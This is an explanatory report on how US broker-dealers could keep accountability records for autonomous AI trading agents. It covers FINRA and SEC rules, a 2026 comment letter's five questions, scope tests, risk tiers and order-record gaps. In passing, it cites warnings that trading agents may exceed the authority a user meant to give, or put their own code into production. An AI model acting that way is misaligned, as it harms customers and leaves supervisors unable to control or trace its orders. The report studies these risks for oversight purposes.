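# Accountability Records for Autonomous Trading Systems in Broker-Dealers

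## What these systems are and what a firm would record about them

An autonomous order-originating system is software that sets or changes the material terms of a securities order, within delegated limits, without a person approving the order at the time. Those terms, or order parameters, include the instrument, side (buy or sell), size, price, order type, timing and venue. Some of these systems are agents, in which an AI model plans the work and calls other software, such as a news feed or an order-entry interface, to carry it out.

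An accountability record is an internal record that a firm would keep of what an autonomous trading system is, who is responsible for it, what it may do, what led to each order and how staff can stop it. The firm is usually a broker-dealer, a company registered with the US securities regulator to trade securities for customers, for itself or both. No US securities rule requires an accountability record by that name, but other rules already require firms to keep parts of one.

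The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) write most of those rules. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers under the SEC's oversight.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The SEC's Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires a broker-dealer that has or provides direct access to a market to run risk controls on the orders it sends there. The books-and-records rules, chiefly SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4, specify which records a firm must make, how long it must keep them and in what form. Firms also report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database that, according to FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*, collects every order, modification, cancellation and execution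 in US stocks and exchange-listed options.

*GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral and applies them to AI as to any other tool. An autonomous system is therefore subject to the existing rules from its first order. It is harder to determine whether the records kept under those rules are enough to explain what the system did.

### The path of one order

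FINRA's investor guide *How Online Stock Trading Works* follows an order for 25 shares of XYZ Inc., a fictional exchange-listed company. The customer enters the order in an app, and it goes to their brokerage firm, not straight to the market as many customers assume. The firm reviews the order against the law, the regulators' rules and its own policies, then decides how to execute it. It can fill the order itself or send it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (a venue that brings buyers and sellers together without being an exchange), or a wholesale broker-dealer, which may trade from its own inventory or pass the order on. In making that choice, the firm owes its customers a duty of best execution, which the SEC's *Executing an Order* describes as seeking the most favorable execution reasonably available.

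Once the order trades, the customer receives a confirmation of 25 shares at $10, for a total of $250. A clearing firm checks that the buyer's details match the seller's, and has one business day to move the shares and the money. People do very little of this work. The brokerage firm's review of the order and its handling of the execution are usually automatic, according to FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025).

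A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches a market, and it is the last point at which anyone can stop a bad order. The Market Access Rule makes these checks compulsory. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the controls must stop orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, apparent duplicates, and orders in securities that the customer or firm may not trade. The duty falls on the broker-dealer with the market access. If the customer's own broker reaches the exchange only through a second firm, the second firm must run the checks and, with narrow exceptions, control them itself.

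In 2014, SEC staff wrote that the controls apply to every order, whether a trader types it in or a computer generates it from pre-programmed instructions. "Pre-programmed instructions" describes an AI agent poorly, but "every order" leaves little room for an exemption. Manual checks alone are enough only when no electronic system is involved before execution, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand.

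A pre-trade control tests an order without access to the reason for it. An order for a permitted stock, in an ordinary size and at a sensible price, will pass even if the system that produced it misread a news story. The later steps leave detailed records, but these also begin with the order. The three ways of trading differ greatly in how they handle the decision that came before it.

### A person, a fixed algorithm and a system that changes its tactics

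Suppose a fund asks its broker to sell 100,000 shares of XYZ by the close of trading. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so a trader or a program has to divide the sale into smaller orders.

A human trader might notice a large buyer and sell 4,000 shares at $10.02 at 10:15. Even if nobody recorded the reason, the trader is identifiable and has a manager, and a supervisor can ask why they sold. The answer may be unreliable because of poor memory or self-interest.

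A fixed algorithm follows a formula. The trader sets it in the morning to sell about 1,280 shares every five minutes for no less than $9.90 each. No one approves the individual orders, but each follows from instructions that a person chose in advance. An engineer with the right version of the code, the settings and the day's market data can rerun the algorithm and should get the same orders. More complex algorithms react to volume or volatility, and the same is true of them as long as the formula for reacting doesn't change.

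FINRA's 2015 guidance on algorithms, *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*, suits software of this kind. It recommends that firms archive versions of their code, keep a summary of each strategy that supervisors can follow without reading the code, and have a way to disable an algorithm quickly, in as few steps as possible. FINRA offered these as effective practices for firms to consider in addition to the binding rules.

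The same sale could instead go to a system that can revise its own tactics, with instructions to get the best price it can by the close and to accept no less than $9.90. It begins with small, regular orders. At eleven o'clock it retrieves a report about one of XYZ's suppliers, forecasts a fall in the price, drops the schedule and sells 30,000 shares in ten minutes across two venues. In the afternoon it cancels its resting orders (those already at a market but not yet executed) because another large seller has appeared. All these steps may be within its instructions, but no person chose them, and they didn't come from a formula that someone could have read that morning.

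Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, makes much the same distinction in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He describes AI agents as programs that plan, decide and act toward a goal without predefined rules, and lists "trade execution agents" among the types that firms are beginning to explore. For such a system, the archived code explains much less than it did for the fixed algorithm. The 30,000-share sale depended on a particular news report, the prices at that moment and how much stock was left to sell. If the system relies on a language model, a second run on identical inputs may produce different orders. There is no trader to ask, and the firm may be unable to recover these details unless it stored them at the time.

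### The July 2026 letter and its five questions

*Supplemental Comment on Agentic Order-Flow Accountability* (Li, 2026) has the most compact list of what a firm should store, in the form of a proposed accountability record for autonomous systems. Zeyuan Li made the proposal on July 24, the day after the SEC (2026) announced a September roundtable on moving US stock markets toward 24-hour trading and invited public comments under File Number 4-913. Li is the founder of W-Axis Lab, an independent research initiative, and had sent the SEC a broader letter, *24-Hour Access Without a 24-Hour Protection Gap* (2026), on July 23.

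Trading hours matter because of staffing. Li points out that an automated strategy can run through the night while the people with the authority to diagnose and contain it are unavailable. Conventional algorithms mostly carry out a bounded strategy configured beforehand. More autonomous systems may pick their own tools, change tactics as the market moves, interact with other automated systems and keep running across supervisors' shifts. Li would define the category by how much discretion a system exercises, regardless of what its vendor calls it.

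Most of the letter deals with other matters, including the danger that many systems will sell at once and the conditions for extending trading hours in stages. Only a few paragraphs discuss the record, and they are built around five questions. The right-hand column below applies those questions to the imaginary XYZ sale.

| Question | What Li would have the firm keep | For the XYZ sale |
|---|---|---|
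| What system acted? | A persistent internal identifier that distinguishes the agent, workflow, model or software version behind the order | "Seller-07", version 3.2 |
| Under whose authority? | A link from the system to a legal entity, an account, a business owner and a supervisory function | The broker-dealer; the fund's account; the head of the execution desk; the desk's supervisor |
| With what authority? | Approved instruments, venues and order types, limits on size or exposure, operating hours, and triggers for escalation | XYZ only, sales only, at most 100,000 shares, no price under $9.90, regular hours, an alert above 25,000 shares in ten minutes |
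| On what information and state? | Enough detail about each event to reconstruct material decisions | The supplier report, the quotes at eleven o'clock, the shares left to sell, the change of plan |
| How could the firm contain it? | Tested means to pause new orders, cancel resting ones where appropriate, isolate a faulty workflow and preserve evidence | A stop command, with the date and result of its last test |

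Li's conditions make the idea easier for a firm to accept. The firm would keep the record internally and make it available to regulators, but the record would not appear in the visible order message or have to expose source code or proprietary strategy. The requirements would increase with a system's message volume, market impact, discretion and connectivity, and with the harm a failed control could do. A retail tool for scheduled purchases would therefore need far less than a fast system that can freely change instruments and venues. Responsibility would start with the regulated firm that deploys the system or gives it access. Li prefers this approach to having regulators guess from an odd pattern of orders that software placed them.

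This is one independent researcher's suggestion, not a rule. The SEC posts every comment it receives without change, so publication on its website implies no endorsement. The file for its *Roundtable on Preparations for 24-Hour Trading* also holds letters from a finance student, several anonymous members of the public and the World Federation of Exchanges. The roundtable, held on September 17, created no obligations either, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Overnight Equity Trading* (2026). Li does not estimate what the record would cost or cite a case in which a firm tried and failed to reconstruct an agent's order.

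The letter does offer a usable arrangement of concerns that others share. FINRA had already suggested, in its *GenAI* chapter, that firms think about how to track and restrict an agent's actions and decisions, and had warned that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give. In their review of research on AI in investing, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) observe that even a profitable strategy can be operationally unacceptable if nobody can reconstruct its source, model version or authorization path. Neither work tests a record like Li's, but both make it less likely that the five questions reflect only one person's concerns.

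### Why the question is live, and who would use the answers

In January 2026, Ruppert reported that FINRA's member firms were moving from discussing agents to early practical use of them. By late September, the retail brokerage Robinhood was opening trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. The company counted more than 150,000 accounts already open for customers' own agents and nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That is about 200 transactions per account, so the figure may include more than completed trades. Roberts found it unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong.

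On October 23, the SEC's Division of Examinations published its priorities for fiscal 2027, which include whether firms' use of AI fits their compliance and supervisory frameworks and matches what they tell investors. The priorities refer to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI", the terms the SEC now uses under Executive Order 14434, as Katten's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) explains. An examiner typically arrives long after the trades, when the system may have changed several times and its developers may have left, so the version number and limits in force on a given day are more useful than a description of the current system.

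While the system is running, a supervisor inside the firm needs the same limits to tell an unusual tactic from an unauthorized one. This is harder during overnight trading, when the staff who normally handle an alert may be asleep.

An incident team has less time than either. SEC staff warned in 2014 that errors in automated processes can compound rapidly. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* quotes Robinhood's own risk disclosures, in which the company concedes that agent trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time." The team first needs to know which system is sending the orders and which command will stop it without shutting down the rest of the firm. It can investigate the reasons after the orders have stopped, provided that stopping them does not erase the evidence.

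The record matters to a customer when a trade comes as a surprise. The Decoder reported that Robinhood holds its users responsible for all of an agent's trades, including those the agent makes without asking first. A customer who disputes a trade has to show what the instruction was and how the agent departed from it. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with the agent's actions, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*. This is a small example of such a record in use. Such a record may settle whether the agent bought the wrong stock. An instruction such as "buy when the price drops" is more open to dispute, and the outcome is likely to depend on what information the agent had when it placed the order.

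## Deciding which systems need a record

Most programs that handle an order on its way to a market make no choices worth recording. Under Li's test, a system would need a record if it is authorized, within delegated limits, to set material order parameters or change its execution approach without a person's approval at the time. "Ordinary deterministic order types" would not need one, even at a firm that uses machine learning elsewhere.

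The letter defines none of these terms, so a firm would have to define them before applying the test. Industry labels don't help much, because FINRA's category of trade execution agents, as Ruppert describes it, includes systems with "varying levels of human oversight", only some of which would need a record.

### Defining the terms

An order parameter is *material* if a different value could change what the customer pays or receives, the firm's exposure, or the order's effect on the market. Instrument, side, size and price clearly qualify, and order type and timing usually do, but an internal ticket number does not. Venue is arguable, and the router case below depends on whether it is material.

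*Delegated constraints* are limits that an authorized person has set in advance, such as a list of permitted stocks or a maximum size. The phrase works better as a description than as a condition, because if it were a condition, the test would exclude an agent connected to the market with no limits.

*Approval* means a person with the power to refuse saw the order's actual terms and accepted them. It is *contemporaneous* if it comes after the system has settled those terms and before the order is sent, while the facts the person relied on still hold. This window may last a few seconds for a fast-moving stock and several hours for a fund purchase. If the system later changes the order, the approval doesn't cover the change.

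The word *determine* is difficult to interpret. A program that sells 1,280 shares every five minutes sets the size and time of each order without human approval, so on a literal reading it needs a record. Li probably didn't intend this, since the letter distinguishes conventional algorithms from more autonomous systems. But "deterministic" is a poor way to mark the difference. A neural network that has stopped learning can give the same output for the same inputs every time, even though nobody could predict that output by reading the network. A simple order-slicing program is easy to understand even if it adds a few random seconds to disguise its timing, which makes it nondeterministic.

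It is more useful to ask whether a competent person could work out the order from the written rule, the settings and the market data. If so, whoever approved the rule determined the order, and the software only did the arithmetic. With that reading, a firm can apply the test as four questions:

1. Can the software's output reach a market as an order, a change or a cancellation without a person retyping it? If not, it needs no record.
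2. Does the software set a material parameter or switch between execution approaches? If not, it needs no record.
3. Could a person work out every order from a written rule that the firm or the customer approved in advance? If so, it needs no record.
4. Does a person approve the final terms of every order before it leaves? If not, the system needs a record.

### Seven hard cases

**A pegged order** follows a reference price, for example by staying one cent below the best bid. It needs no record because the customer chose both the reference and the gap, even though its price may change hundreds of times a day without anyone's approval. Software that chose the gap itself during trading would need a record.

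**A customer's monthly purchase scheduler** that buys $200 of one fund on the first of each month is also out of scope, since the customer fixed every term. The letter is ambiguous on this point because it describes lighter obligations for a retail scheduling tool, which implies that such a tool has some obligations. That description better fits a tool that picks the day or the fund.

**A volume-weighted execution algorithm** splits a large order so that its average price is close to the market's volume-weighted average. It doesn't need a record if it uses a fixed volume curve. If a learned model forecasts the volume, the formula is still fixed, but nobody could work out one of its inputs by hand. Li's exemption may or may not cover this case, because it refers to order types and this is a whole algorithm. A reasonable compromise is to exempt the algorithm if the forecast can change each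 slice only a little, say 10% either side of the schedule, but require a record if the forecast can cause the algorithm to complete the whole order by noon.

**A smart order router with a machine-learned venue ranker** is in scope because the machine learning itself chooses the venue, though it would usually need only a light record. Even when the price limit and size are fixed, the venue affects whether the order fills and at what price. Li includes approved venues among the limits that a firm should record.

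**A model that proposes trades for approval in batches of 200** is in scope unless the firm can show that the approver actually reviews the trades. An approver who spends ten minutes on a batch has three seconds for each trade. The firm would need evidence that the approver saw each order's terms, could reject individual orders, and sometimes did. Review is easier to show if the batch is one rebalancing repeated across 200 client accounts, because a single judgment may cover all of them.

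**An agent that writes a fixed strategy and then stops** is no longer running when the orders go out. If a person read and approved the program before it went live, the firm can treat it like any other fixed algorithm. If the agent put its own code into production, the agent determined the orders in advance and needs a record. It is less clear how well the approver must understand the code, but someone who signs off on a program they can't follow hasn't approved a rule in the sense of question 3. An agent that returns every night to rewrite the strategy hasn't stopped, so the firm should treat the agent and the strategy as one system.

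**An agent that directs other agents** may never send an order. It might tell one agent to cut the holding in technology shares and another to hedge, and leave the details to them. It is in scope because its instructions determine the instrument and the side. Any agent below it that determines the remaining terms is also in scope. Li's definition doesn't mention chains of systems, so a firm could argue that only the last agent counts. The firm would then have a good record of how the price was chosen but no record of the decision to sell.

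### How much record each system needs

Li would scale the requirements by the five factors in the table below, but gives no thresholds. FINRA similarly suggests in its *GenAI* chapter that supervision may need to fit the type and scope of each agent.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, provides a partial precedent by treating high-frequency trading as a special class of algorithmic trading. RegTech Intelligence explains that the class depends on infrastructure that minimizes delay, the absence of human intervention in individual orders, and high message rates. These criteria mostly measure speed, so they would exclude an agent that sends 40 orders a day but can choose any stock, which is a good reason to score discretion as well.

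The table below gives each factor one to three points, with two for anything in between. The scale is an illustration that a firm would have to adjust to its own trading. The first system, "Fund buyer", invests $200 a month in a large exchange-traded index fund for each of 50,000 customers and picks the day by forecasting the price. The second is Seller-07, the system that sold 100,000 shares of XYZ.

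| Factor | 1 point | 3 points | Fund buyer | Seller-07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message volume | Under 100 a day | Over 10,000 a day | 3 | 2 |
| Market impact | Too small to move a price | Could move several securities | 1 | 2 |
| Discretion | One term, from a short list | Instrument, side or level of risk | 1 | 2 |
| Connectivity | One account, one route | Many accounts, or tools it can add itself | 3 | 2 |
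| Consequences of control failure | Small loss in one account | Losses for many customers, or a threat to the firm's capital | 3 | 2 |
| Total | | | 11 | 10 |

A firm might keep a light record for systems that score 5 to 7, a standard one for 8 to 11 and a full one for 12 to 15. The light record could be a single page listing the system's owner, limits and stop command. A standard record would add stored evidence for large orders and changes of tactics. A full record would hold evidence for every order and add regular tests by staff outside the trading desk.

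Fund buyer scores higher than expected for a savings tool. It would score 5 in a single account, but across the firm its forecast could pick the same day for everyone and send 50,000 orders worth $10 million, so a firm should score the whole deployment. The two systems land in the same tier for different reasons. Seller-07 needs good evidence of why it changed tactics, while Fund buyer makes one simple choice and mainly needs a stop command that works. A firm can use the total to decide how much effort a system deserves and the individual scores to decide where that effort should go.

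A firm could also lower its scores by splitting one system into several small ones. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and large investment firms, expects firms not to break a significant change to a trading algorithm into smaller changes that would each get less rigorous testing (PRA, 2018). The same principle would work for tiers.

### Token approval and ordinary algorithms

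Human approval shouldn't exempt a system from needing a record, because a firm could then avoid keeping one by having an employee routinely approve every order. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, takes a similar view. Firms where a trader must authorize "single or multiple orders" before they go out may argue that they don't trade algorithmically, but ESMA rejects this argument because an algorithm still determined the orders' parameters.

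The objection succeeds against Li's wording, which doesn't explain what approval requires. One remedy is to make the firm prove its approvals by reporting the time spent on each batch, the number of rejections, and the results of tests in which staff put a wrong order in a practice queue. The other is to let approval lower a system's tier while keeping the system in scope. The second is probably better because it is easier to check and still rewards a firm for having a person look at the orders. Question 4 would then affect only the size of the record.

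The opposite complaint is that the test covers ordinary algorithms. The same complaint applies to Li's text, because its exemption protects order types and a cautious lawyer would conclude that a volume-weighted algorithm needs a record. Question 3 solves most of the problem but leaves some fast and potentially dangerous software without an accountability record. A fixed algorithm can send bad orders as quickly as any agent. The gap is tolerable because the firm can rerun the archived code, and because the Market Access Rule and FINRA's supervision rule apply to the algorithm anyway.

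A fixed algorithm may still change over time, however. ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting after changes to decision rules, instruments, venues, risk controls or data feeds, and after retraining a machine-learning component. These are also sensible times to repeat the four questions.

FINRA's standard for a change is narrower than ESMA's. *Regulatory Notice 16-21*, which explains which developers of trading algorithms must register as securities traders, says that a change of data feed is generally not a "significant modification". That makes sense for a fixed formula, but a new feed may alter the behavior of a system that reads the news more than new code would, so ESMA's list is safer to follow.

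### The wider line in Europe

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention, even if it determines only one parameter. ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022) applies the definition to software that slices an order or redirects the unexecuted part to another venue, but not to software that only chooses where to send an unchanged order. The definition also excludes tools that only alert a trader to an opportunity, provided the execution isn't algorithmic.

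FINRA's 2016 definition is also broad, covering any automated system that generates or routes orders, except one that only routes whole orders to a market. The three tests produce different results for the seven cases.

| Case | Li's test, using the four questions | FINRA's 2016 definition | EU definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegged order | Out | In, if the firm's software generates the orders | In, if the firm's software moves the price |
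| Volume-weighted algorithm | Out, if the rule is fixed | In | In |
| Router with learned ranker, whole orders only | In | Out | Unclear |
| Batches of 200 | In, unless approval is real | In, if the system generates the orders | In |
| Agent that writes a strategy and stops | Out, if a person approved the code | Strategy is in | Strategy is in |
| Monthly scheduler | Out | Not addressed | Probably out |
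| Agent that directs agents | In | In, if the chain generates orders | In |

The router is the one case where Li's test may be broader than the others. ESMA's position on routers is unclear. The 2026 briefing excludes systems that only route orders but includes those that choose a venue by cost, speed or execution quality "beyond simple routing". A learned ranker chooses venues this way, but it may change nothing else about the order.

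Trading by an agent that invents its own tactics probably still counts as algorithmic trading. Under an EU regulation that the UK has kept in its own law, a system has limited human intervention when it makes decisions "according to pre-determined parameters" (Better Regulation, *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*). A firm might argue that the agent has no such parameters, but in its briefing ESMA lists strategies driven by machine learning as algorithmic trading and tells firms to allow for signals from generative AI when they set pre-trade controls.

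The EU definition of algorithmic trading is broad because many requirements depend on it, including testing, monitoring and the ability to cancel all orders at once. ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. If US firms used the same definition to decide which systems need accountability records, they would have to document a lot of software whose behavior is already clear from its code. The EU definition is better suited to the inventory, the list from which a firm selects the systems that need a record.

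### Building the inventory

A useful inventory lists every program that could plausibly be in scope, including those the firm excluded, with the answers to the four questions beside each one. An examiner can then see the reason for each exclusion, and staff know what to recheck after a change.

FINRA has no rule that requires an inventory of autonomous systems. The nearest US guidance, FINRA's 2015 *Regulatory Notice 15-09* on algorithms, suggests that firms track new trading code and material changes to existing code. In the UK, the PRA is more specific and expects a single inventory that gives each algorithm's purpose, status, owner, approval date, scope and restrictions, among other details. It also expects staff who didn't develop the algorithms to review the inventory at least once a year. A US firm could copy these fields and add the scope decision, the tier and the date of the last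 check.

A firm also has to decide what counts as one entry. ESMA notes that some firms may group many instruments and venues into one strategy, while others may claim to have thousands of strategies. It therefore defines a strategy by its decision logic and trading objective. The PRA is stricter and treats any variation, such as a regional version, as a new algorithm. For agents, a practical rule is one entry for each combination of objective and limits. Two copies of Seller-07 with the same instructions would share an entry, and a copy with permission to buy would get its own.

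Firms tend to miss systems in areas that make less use of algorithms. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed firms' practices before MiFID II took effect, and its *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) criticizes firms that made only a basic search, finding the algorithms on well-established desks but often overlooking those other areas. Practices had improved by the time of the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten trading firms. Most had complete inventories, but some didn't record who was approved to operate each algorithm, and some that used third-party algorithms had a poor technical understanding of how the vendor had developed them.

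A firm can find more of its systems by starting from the orders than by sending each desk a questionnaire, which will find only the systems that people know about and are willing to declare. The firm lists every login, software key and connection that can send, change or cancel an order, and asks the holder of each what is using it. It then compares the answers with a few days of order messages. Orders from a trader's login at three in the morning, or ten in one second, suggest that software is using the login. Li objects to regulators assigning responsibility on the basis of such patterns, but inside a firm they are an easy way to decide whom to ask.

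Employees with their own AI tools are one of two groups that need a separate search. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* notes that staff may have access to personal versions of Claude, ChatGPT and similar products that the firm has not approved. A chatbot needs no record if a trader asks for its opinion and then types the order, because the trader has made the decision. But if the trader lets an agent operate the order screen, the firm has an undeclared trading system running under a human's name.

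The second group is agents that customers use to trade. Neil McDonald, US head of the brokerage Moomoo, expects agents could account for a significant share of trading on its platform by the end of 2026, according to Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*. An agent that connects through a broker's dedicated channel is easy to list, but one that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer. The broker may find it only from the timing of its activity or by asking the customer. Brokers can reduce the number of undetected agents by making the dedicated channel easy to use and requiring customers to declare any agent that trades for them.

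To keep the inventory current, the firm can refuse to issue a new order-entry credential until the system that will use it is listed. It can also give staff a deadline to claim existing credentials, then revoke any that remain unclaimed.

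## What existing order records already capture

A firm can take part of an accountability record from records it already keeps. Rule 17a-3 requires a memorandum of each order, and the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) receives reports of most of what happens to the order afterward. Both records describe the order in detail but contain very little about the software that chose its terms. FINRA's guidance on AI covers the software, but following it is optional.

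### The order memorandum, field by field

The order memorandum is the modern form of the paper ticket that brokers once filled in for each trade. Paragraph (a)(6) of Rule 17a-3, in the June 2026 text of eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a memorandum for every brokerage order and for "any other instruction" to buy or sell a security, even if no trade follows. The table below shows the completed fields for one order from Seller-07, the system selling 100,000 shares of XYZ for a fund. Seller-07 offers 1,500 shares at $9.97 at 11:03 and lowers the price to $9.95 shortly afterward.

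| Field | Entry for this order | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and conditions | Sell 1,500 XYZ at $9.97 or better | Why that size and price |
| Changes and cancellations | Price lowered to $9.95 | Whether a person or the system lowered it |
| Account | The fund's account | Which system was trading for the account |
| Time received | 9:12, when the fund's instruction arrived | |
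| Time of entry | 11:03, when the firm sent the order out | What the system did in the meantime |
| Execution | $9.95, at 11:05 | |
| Associated person responsible for the account, if any | The fund's representative at the firm | Whether that person knew of the order |
| Anyone else who entered or accepted the order | The employee who took the fund's instruction | That no person entered the 11:03 order |
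| Notation of electronic entry by the customer | None, because the fund telephoned | |
| Mark for discretionary authority | Open to argument | How much freedom the system had |

An examiner could use these entries to check that the fund received the right price, or that the firm never sold below $9.90. But in the 111 minutes between the fund's instruction and this order, Seller-07 read the supplier report and dropped its schedule, and the memorandum has no field for that change of plan. The rule also doesn't require the time of a change in an order's terms, only the time of execution or cancellation, and that only "to the extent feasible". Under this rule alone, a system that reprices an order forty times could leave a record of forty prices without the times needed to compare them with the market.

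The table assumes a separate memorandum for each small order, because the rule covers orders and instructions "given or received" and an order the firm sends to an exchange looks like one it has given. A firm could treat the fund's 100,000-share instruction as the only order and the small orders as its way of carrying it out. It would then have one memorandum for the whole day, with almost no trace of Seller-07's decisions.

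A trader's prompt to an agent may also count as an instruction. The rule's definition says instructions "include" those between partners and employees of the firm, which leaves room for others. A prompt to sell 100,000 shares of XYZ by the close for no less than $9.90 contains the terms of an order, so a cautious firm would keep it. It is less clear whether messages between agents count. If "cut the holding in technology shares" is an instruction when a manager sends it to a trader, there is some reason to treat it as one when software sends it to software. But taken literally, that reading would also cover the internal messages of any ordinary order-slicing program, and the SEC seems unlikely to want a memorandum of each.

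Trading for the firm's own account produces fewer records. Under paragraph (a)(7), the firm records each completed purchase or sale with its price and, where feasible, its time. It must record the fuller list of fields only when it trades with a customer that isn't a broker-dealer. If an agent trading the firm's money sends 10,000 orders and cancels 9,900, the paragraph requires memoranda of the trades resulting from the other 100. The words "any other instruction" in paragraph (a)(6) may cover some of the canceled orders, but the CAT is a more dependable source for them, at least in stocks and options.

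### When no person entered the order

An associated person is, roughly, an owner, manager or employee of the firm whose work is more than clerical. Software can't be one, because the Securities Exchange Act, the 1934 law behind the rule, defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body. For the 11:03 order, the firm therefore names the fund's representative, who may not have known the order existed, and the employee who took the original instruction. The firm can complete every field correctly without mentioning Seller-07.

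The rule's history explains its emphasis on people. The SEC (2001) expanded these records in amendments that it said largely codified what prudent firms already did. In later questions and answers, the SEC said the purpose was to help regulators, particularly state regulators, examine sales practices. An examiner reviewing sales practices wants to know which representative dealt with the customer, and the fields are well suited to showing that.

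Paragraph (a)(12) of Rule 17a-3 is a useful model for software. It requires a list of every associated person, with "every internal identification number or code" the firm has assigned to them. An examiner who finds a trader's code on a memorandum can use the list to find the trader's name and office, and from there an employment history. The rule requires no such list for systems, so an examiner could not look up a code like "Seller-07" unless the firm had built its own list.

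Some electronic systems that generate the memorandum can accept only the name of the representative responsible for the account. The rule allows a firm using such a system to leave out the other people if it can produce a separate record identifying them when a regulator asks. An accountability record could work the same way for software, so firms wouldn't have to redesign their order tickets.

Orders that customers enter electronically need only a notation of that fact. A customer-connected agent is one that the customer has chosen, often from a third party, and linked to a brokerage account. Its orders arrive through the customer's electronic access, so the notation is loosely true, but it doesn't distinguish them from orders the customer placed by tapping "buy" on a phone. On a stricter reading, an outside company that runs the agent may be a person who entered the order on the customer's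 behalf, and the broker would have to name it. The argument for this reading is weaker when the agent runs on the customer's own computer, because the company has then only supplied a tool. A broker can avoid the dispute by adding a code for agent entry beside the notation, which the rule doesn't prohibit.

The memorandum and the system may be at different companies. A firm that introduces customers to a clearing broker on a fully disclosed basis need not duplicate the transaction records that the clearing broker makes and keeps, though it remains responsible for their accuracy. If the introducing firm runs the agent, an examiner may find the order records at the clearing broker and everything about the agent at the introducing firm.

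### Whether an agent's order is discretionary

Rule 17a-3 requires a firm to mark any customer order that it or an associated person enters by exercising discretionary authority. An examiner can see from the mark that someone other than the customer chose the trade. This is the closest thing in the rule to a flag for autonomous trading, but it depends on who holds the authority, not on how the order was generated.

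When a customer lets the firm's own agent pick stocks for an account, the better reading is that the firm exercises the customer's authority through the agent and must mark the order as discretionary. The rule refers to discretion exercised by the "member, broker or dealer", not only by its staff. One could argue that software only calculates and so exercises no discretion, but a firm could then remove the mark from its records by automating the judgment it used to make by hand.

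If the same customer connects an agent from another company, the customer gives the authority to that agent or its provider. Neither the broker nor its staff has any discretion, so the rule as worded does not require a mark on the order. Two agents could therefore make the same trade for the same reason and leave different records.

Whether to mark Seller-07's orders as discretionary is less clear. The fund chose the stock, the side and the total, and left the timing, prices, venues and slice sizes to the firm. FINRA's rule on discretionary accounts, Rule 3260, has long made an exception for choosing the time or price of an order for a definite amount of a specified security. Rule 17a-3 contains no such exception, but a firm could reasonably apply the same one and not mark Seller-07's orders as discretionary. To check such a reading, a firm can start with FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related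 Interpretations* (2026), which prints official interpretations beneath the passages they concern.

Firms could use a separate internal flag for autonomy to distinguish it from discretion. Marking every order from an autonomous system as discretionary would be a poor solution, because examiners use that mark to find trades that customers didn't choose, and thousands of routine executions would obscure them.

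For discretionary accounts that belong to individuals, the firm must keep the dated signature of each customer who grants the authority and of "each natural person" who receives it. An agent can't sign, but an employee could accept the authority and use the agent as a tool, so the examiner would at least have a name. If the customer grants the authority to the firm itself, there may be no natural person who receives it, and a complete record could contain only the customer's signature.

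### How the CAT follows an order

The CAT shows an order's movements much better than the memorandum does. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and broker-dealers report when they receive or originate an order, route it, receive it from another firm, change it, cancel it or execute it. Reporting origination matters for firms that trade with their own money, because their unexecuted orders may have no memorandum.

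Each firm gives the order its own identifier. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that operates the database, links these identifiers from firm to firm in a "daisy chain" and assigns a single code, the CAT-Order-ID, to the whole sequence. The links also cover orders that a firm creates by combining or dividing others. For the XYZ sale, a regulator could start from the fund's 100,000 shares, find every piece Seller-07 sent, and follow each to the venue where it traded or to its cancellation. The morning's small, regular sales and the 30,000 shares sold in ten minutes would both stand out.

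The CAT must also supply consolidated quotes and trade reports alongside the orders, so the regulator could see that nothing unusual was happening to XYZ's price at eleven o'clock, when the selling sped up. It couldn't see which prices had reached Seller-07 by then, or that Seller-07 had read a report about a supplier. From the CAT alone, an examiner could at most notice the change and ask the firm about it.

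The CAT also gives each customer an identifier, the CAT Customer ID (CCID), which lets a regulator collect one customer's trading across accounts, brokers and markets. For agents, it is often more useful to group the many customers whose accounts follow the same software. If 5,000 people connect one company's agent and it sells the same stock for all of them, the CAT will show 5,000 separate customers selling together, but not that they share an agent.

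A large trader ID comes closer to what a regulator would need. The SEC issues one to anyone who exercises investment discretion over accounts that trade at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, so the ID follows the decision-maker across accounts. But it identifies a person or company, and it is debatable whether a company that only supplies an agent exercises discretion over its users' accounts. The thresholds are also high enough that Fund buyer would reach only half the daily dollar figure even if it sent all its customers' orders on the same day.

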